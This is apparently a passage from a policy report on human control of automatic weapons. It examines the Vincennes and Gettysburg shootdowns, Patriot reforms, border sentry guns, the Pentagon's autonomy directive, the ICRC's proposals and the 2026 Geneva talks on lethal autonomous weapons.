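Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which recovered Aegis's recorded data. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian IFF code. Sailors in the combat information centre told Rogers that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, as an attacking fighter might. At about the time of the launch, one report put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, when it was at about 12,000 feet and climbing.

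The mistake began when an operator reported an IFF code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought he had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment querying the area around the airport. Once the crew had heard "F-14", they interpreted later information to fit it. The aircraft didn't answer radio warnings, but most of these were on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. Somebody suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged this but didn't change his mind.

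Aegis made it easy to get the airliner's altitude wrong. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show it, so operators had to read it from small displays and compare successive numbers to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. Later analysts suggested that a change of track number was another cause. The system had given the airliner a new number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone who typed in the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's altitude. *Machine Failing* (2024), which studies both Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns, argues that the causes of such accidents can go back decades, to software that contractors designed with too little help from the people who would use it.

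A person's approval is meant to catch the machine's mistakes, but it can also add new ones, depending on what the person believes and how easily they can check it. On Vincennes, Aegis had the correct altitude and the crew introduced the mistake. If they had accepted what Aegis recorded, they would have had a strong reason to hold fire.

The case doesn't show that Aegis should have decided alone, because nobody knows whether an automatic setting would have spared an aircraft that was flying towards the ship and ignoring warnings. Human judgement also worked better on the nearby frigate Sides. Its commander, David Carlson, had concluded that the aircraft was not a threat, though he was not fighting gunboats at close range at the time.

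Fogarty recommended improving Aegis's altitude display, and the Navy began a long research programme on how crews make decisions under stress. The Army learned less from the accident. Hawley's team reviewed two decades of human-factors documents on Patriot and found no mention of Vincennes.

### USS Gettysburg in December 2024

Before dawn on 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi anti-ship missiles. The two aviators in the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

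The captain, Justin Hodges, decided to shoot, so a human was again in the loop. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

Gettysburg had repeatedly lost Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, and its IFF often malfunctioned, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The sailors on watch did not know IFF was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that people aboard believed every friendly aircraft had already landed, and that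 the system listed the two jets as "unknown".

This was a less obvious kind of automation bias, because Gettysburg's crew drew a conclusion from a missing symbol, whereas the Patriot crews had believed a false one. The lack of an IFF response from the two jets would have been a reason for suspicion if IFF had been working, but it was broken, so the crew could infer nothing from this.

Unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, Gettysburg's crew had other evidence. They knew that the carrier was recovering aircraft, and a late change in the jets' tasks had surprised Hodges enough that he called his superiors about it. The investigators concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. Hodges no longer had a clear picture of the situation, and his team could not help him regain one.

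The strike group's battle watch captain also took too long to order a cease-fire. Somebody said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the order came almost five minutes after the first report. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, where sailors did not challenge the decision to fire strongly enough, and too little joint training. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group whose aircraft it had to recognise.

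The Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025. It found that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and says it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the shootdown. It also started 15 training initiatives. Much of the published investigation is redacted, including any punishments. No public test yet shows whether a crew with the new software and training would do better.

### Whether the Patriot reforms worked

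After White's death, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required crews to get its specific permission for every engagement. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile would often arrive before the permission did. No more Iraqi missiles came, so his view was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

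The Army also improved the software and gave battalion command posts satellite radios, according to its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). It began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the computer's classification. The British board's reviewer recommended checking IFF with a control station after every take-off and having a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

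In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software with a larger command team, because it had come to doubt that two people in a van were enough. Hawley reported that simulated friendly-fire shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent". Ten years later he wrote that they still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script, and that training was not much longer. Crews also moved to other jobs before they became expert.

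### Lessons for guns at sea and on borders

Patriot's standby order failed because the tactical director did not connect "ready" with "fire". A border gun could have the same flaw. If a customer left the Super aEgis II in automatic mode but locked, the gun might fire as soon as an operator entered the password, even if the operator only meant to be prepared. It is unclear from public descriptions whether DODAAM's software prevents this. Armies could test for the flaw before deployment, and the display could warn the operator that the next action will let the gun fire.

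Waiting is a much better safeguard on land borders than at sea. Alpha Battery avoided killing a second pilot because its officers took time to look at the data, and the operator of a border gun can often do the same. The crew of a close-in gun usually can't wait, so they have to know where friendly aircraft are before the gun selects a target. That knowledge easily goes out of date when flight plans change or a data link fails, as the Gettysburg case shows.

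Boredom and false alarms may be a bigger problem for operators of border guns than they were for Patriot crews. Real attackers are very rare at most fences, so even accurate software would mostly flag harmless people. Operators might become too suspicious of its alerts, as soldiers on the Lebanese border did before 2006, or approve them out of habit. Training should therefore include convincing false targets, which the Patriot crews in Kuwait never had. A second camera running the same software would be a poor check on the first because both could make the same mistake, which is also why agreement between Patriot batteries was a poor check. It would be better to radio any patrol that might be in the area.

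*Meaning-less Human Control* uses several of these accidents to question whether this kind of supervision amounts to control. Patriot's operators could at least order a missile to destroy itself in flight, which the Army board thought the tactical director should have done. The operator of a Phalanx or a border gun can stop the next burst, but not the bullets already in the air.

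## Whether supervising an automatic weapon counts as human control

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, such as Phalanx in automatic mode. Governments, lawyers and researchers disagree about whether that operator is in control.

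### What the Pentagon requires

The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The computer may still find, track and rank targets and time the shot, as Smart Shooter's does. A specific group means something like one particular formation of tanks, not a general class of targets. So under the Pentagon's definition, a captain who sets Phalanx to fire at anything fast and on course for the ship has not selected a target.

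Under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, designers of both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require anyone to approve each shot. Because the rule includes commanders, someone far from the gun may make that judgement hours before it fires.

Under other, more concrete requirements, the controls must show the weapon's status and make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the weapon will perform. The Patriot battery that fired in 2003 when an officer only wanted its launchers ready probably would not have met that standard.

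The directive also requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. It exempts from this approval supervised weapons that "select and engage materiel targets for local defense" against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. To qualify, a weapon must defend a base with people in it, a crewed ship or vehicle, or an uncrewed vehicle on operations.

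Materiel is the military's word for equipment, and presumably includes aircraft and boats, even with people aboard. The exemption therefore covers a gun that picks out missiles, shells or drones, but not one that picks out people on foot. An American sentry gun with a mode for selecting people by itself would need both reviews, even if, like the Super aEgis II, it also had a setting that required human approval to fire. So would Bullfrog, if the Marines bought it for use against drones and later wanted it to select people. The military could still field such a gun, because the officials could approve it, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

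This wording took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a directive from 2012. Any later amendment could change the details.

Under the directive, a weapon counts as supervised only if its operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A sailor usually can't stop Phalanx's first burst, so whether the gun meets the definition depends on how much damage is acceptable, which the directive doesn't specify.

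### The case that supervision has become a formality

Two political scientists, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, argue that the people who supervise air defence weapons often have no meaningful control over them. For *Meaning-less Human Control*, published in 2021, they catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems from around the world and examined how people and computers had worked together in four systems that shot down the wrong aircraft. The four were Aegis, on Vincennes, Patriot, and the systems that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020.

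Bode and Watts call control "meaningless" in two senses. In a given engagement, the operator may be unable to deliberate because the weapon is too fast and the task too complicated. Control has also come to mean less over the decades, as designers moved one task after another to the computer. Operators now have what Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They have little to do until something goes wrong, and then they have seconds to work out what error the computer has made.

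Armed forces bought and used such weapons for decades. Bode and Watts argue more broadly that this led governments to accept a person with an override button and a few seconds to use it as enough human control, although no government announced such a standard. If they are right, diplomats could agree on a demanding rule about human control, and armed forces would interpret it as permitting whatever they were already doing.

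Bode and Watts want international law to require three things of anyone who operates such a weapon. Operators must understand how it chooses targets, including its known faults, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the computer's choice instead of trusting it too much. They should also be able to abort an attack. Bode and Watts accept that a weapon's design and the limits on its use matter, but consider the operator's role at the moment of use decisive.

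The catalogue is good evidence that automation has spread widely through air defence, but weaker evidence of what operators do. Watts's own later warning about the limits of open sources applies here, because a list of a weapon's features can't show what an operator did in a particular strike.

The four case studies examine the operators more closely, but all four systems had failed. They can show how supervision breaks down but not how often, since nobody has published a count of the times an operator stopped a bad engagement. The mistakes also differed, as the Patriot crews believed a computer that was wrong, whereas the crew of Vincennes misread accurate data. Much less is public about what the crews that shot down the airliners in 2014 and 2020 saw on their screens.

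The unspoken standard is the hardest part to test, because the only evidence for it is government practice, which varies. The Pentagon's exemption covers only materiel targets, and the buyers of the Super aEgis II wanted a person to approve each shot. So accepting automatic fire against missiles has not led everyone to accept it against people. But the ICRC reports that armed forces are investing in autonomous weapons for a wider range of targets and situations, as Bode and Watts would expect.

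### The reply that people exercise control in advance

Defenders of automatic weapons can answer that Bode and Watts are looking for control at the wrong moment. Before a warship's gun fires, people have decided where the ship will sail, which airspace friendly aircraft must avoid and what speed and course will make an object a target. They have also written the rules of engagement and chosen when to switch the gun to automatic. They may have had hours to make these choices, with charts, flight schedules and legal advice. Having a sailor approve each shot would add a few seconds' thought, and if several supersonic missiles were approaching, that delay could let one hit and sink the ship.

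Some of the accidents support this argument. The captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg authorised the launches themselves, so requiring a human's approval didn't save the aircraft. On Gettysburg, a working IFF system and a reliable data link might have.

An alert sailor has time to approve fire at a single subsonic missile, so requiring approval for each shot would not make all missile defence useless. The argument that it would make defence useless is sound for supersonic missiles, or for several missiles arriving together.

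The ICRC wants strict new rules for these weapons but agrees that the legal judgement has to come beforehand. In its view, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, because nobody has to intervene after that. At that moment the commander must ensure that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, throughout its area and for as long as it is switched on, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. Advance control is therefore sufficient only if the commander can predict fairly well what might trigger the gun.

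Commanders can often do this with the autonomous weapons now in use. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships. Most of these weapons are used where there are no civilians, and almost all have an operator who watches them and can step in. The ICRC doesn't think these limits answer every concern. In a war, for example, the enemy will try to deceive the sensors, which makes a weapon less reliable than it was in peacetime.

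The Pentagon's definitions also show that when a captain chooses a class of targets for the gun, nobody decides whether a particular approaching object belongs to that class. This gap in control is small when the targets are missiles.

### Applying the reply to people at a fence

The ICRC argues that a target's legal status has to stay the same from when a commander activates the weapon until it fires. A missile almost always meets this condition, but a bus may not, because it might carry soldiers for a while and then return to civilian use. The status of a person at a border fence can change even faster, and a commander cannot enter that change into the settings an hour earlier.

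Closing off an area also works less well on land than at sea. A navy can warn aircraft to stay away from a ship and check on radar whether they comply. Israel's army closed a strip of land inside Gaza but didn't mark it, and civilians entered it. A high barrier with clear signs would keep most people out. Some who still got through would be attackers, but others might be lost or trying to defect, and the same gun settings would apply to all of them.

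The problem grows the longer the gun stays on automatic, and a fence needs guarding every night for years. Suppose one harmless person strays into a closed strip each month, on average. If a commander puts the gun on automatic for an hour during an attack, the chance that someone harmless turns up is about one in 700. If the gun stays on automatic all year, about 12 harmless people will walk in front of it. The settings are the same in both cases, but only in the first could the commander reasonably expect no one harmless to come.

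At a fence, the reply works best during a mass attack, because the commander can see the attack and there may be too few operators to approve every shot. Even then, the commander would have to predict who besides the attackers might be there. On 7 October 2023, for example, attackers were taking hostages back across the Gaza border within hours.

Armies have long used mines, which go off when someone comes near. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Soldiers have tried to control mines in advance with maps, fences and warning signs, but the harm to civilians was so great that many states banned anti-personnel mines. A supervised sentry gun is clearly better than a mine because somebody can see who is coming and switch it off, but the gun loses most of that advantage if nobody is watching.

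At a fence, then, an operator with a veto has to provide much of the control that people exercise in advance at sea, and usually has minutes to do so. But with that much time, the army could require approval for each shot and lose very little.

### The Red Cross and governments on defensive weapons

The ICRC classes close-in weapon systems as autonomous weapons, or as weapons with autonomous modes, but it does not want to ban them. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the ICRC's representative, Gisel, stressed that the organization was not calling for a ban on all autonomous weapons. It wants to prohibit those whose effects people can't adequately predict and those that target people. For the rest, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and number of strikes, along with effective supervision and a way to switch the weapons off in time.

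The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the ban on targeting people. The wording would prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used" so that a person's presence, approach or touch sets them off. A Super aEgis II might fall under the ban even if its owner always required approval, because its maker designed it with modes that fire without approval. The ban would not cover a gun that could fire only when a person pressed a button.

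The working paper would also restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. Phalanx could still fire automatically at missiles and enemy warplanes. Firing automatically at small boats would be much harder to justify because many are civilian.

The ICRC has two reasons for treating weapons aimed at people more strictly, besides the difficulty of telling who is protected. Police and border forces might adopt them outside wars, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them. Both arguments are weaker for a ship's gun, because few people outside a navy would want one or could run it.

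Britain's position on weapons like Phalanx is less clear. Bode and Watts describe the British government as publicly opposed to developing autonomous weapons, though it has paid for research into technology that would make them possible. The Royal Navy also uses Phalanx, which has an automatic mode. These facts are consistent only if Britain doesn't regard a supervised defensive gun as the kind of weapon it opposes. At United Nations talks in September 2026, the British delegate called the text under discussion a careful balance and said it should be "legally and operationally sound". The delegate demanded nothing on defensive weapons in those remarks, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). South Korea was ready to accept the text as it stood.

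Turkey's delegate was more explicit when the country joined the consensus, saying that a paragraph on human control did not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised earlier, including for self-protection. Turkey also denied that the text required constant direct human control, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. This position is close to the argument that people exercise control in advance, and it would suit a navy that runs its guns in automatic mode.

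The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing on the talks by their Dutch chair, lists the inclusion of existing defensive systems as a controversial point. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a related dispute over the word "lethal". The chair tried to settle it by specifying that a weapon could count as lethal even if an army sometimes used it only to destroy objects.

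### What governments agreed in Geneva in 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its group of government experts adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement. According to Exeter law professor Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the group describes a lethal autonomous weapon as any combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator stepping in.

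In November, a conference of all the member states had to decide what to do with these elements. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governed these weapons. On 21 November, the states instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Once the draft is finished, the states will decide whether to make it binding.

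Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had led the push for a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Nobody has decided whether the future rules will cover existing defensive weapons. Many of them seem to fit the description adopted in September. That description covers weapons by what they can do, so a gun with an automatic mode could count even while its crew was operating it manually. It also refers to "loss of life", which Phalanx and Patriot can cause because, as the accidents show, they can shoot down crewed aircraft as well as missiles. A defence that could hit only rockets and shells, which have nobody aboard, would have a better claim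 to fall outside the description.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, specified that a weapon could still qualify as autonomous if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. If the final agreement keeps this rule, having officers set the target criteria in advance could help a navy show that it controls the weapon, but not that the weapon isn't autonomous.

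The same draft allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Governments can therefore ask for an exemption for their ships' guns during the next two years. They may not need one, because the draft would have regulated most autonomous weapons rather than banned them. It called for limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and for a way to deactivate the weapon in time. Phalanx could probably meet these conditions if its crew switched it to automatic only when they expected an attack.

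The status of a gun with remote control and detection software is less certain. Sari warns in EJIL: Talk! that the word "capable" could cover many separate parts of a network, including sensors that are not themselves weapons. If an army connected its border cameras to a remote-controlled machine gun, the combination might qualify once it could fire without an operator. A software lock like the one Allen Control Systems describes on Bullfrog raises a similar difficulty. One government might call such a gun incapable of firing at people by itself, while another might say that a software update would be enough to let it do so.

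The elements also restricted the targeting of people less than the ICRC wanted. In an August working paper, the ICRC objected that the draft did not ban targeting people and no longer included an earlier restriction on the types of target. Stop Killer Robots criticised the November decision for delaying a ban on weapons that target people, according to JURIST. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law blog on 3 December, urged states to consider such a ban again.

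Any agreement under this convention would apply to armed conflicts. It probably wouldn't cover a sentry gun that a country used against smugglers or migrants in peacetime, even if it restricted an identical gun in war. Whether it would apply at the Korean border is debatable, because the 1953 armistice stopped the fighting but no peace treaty has followed.
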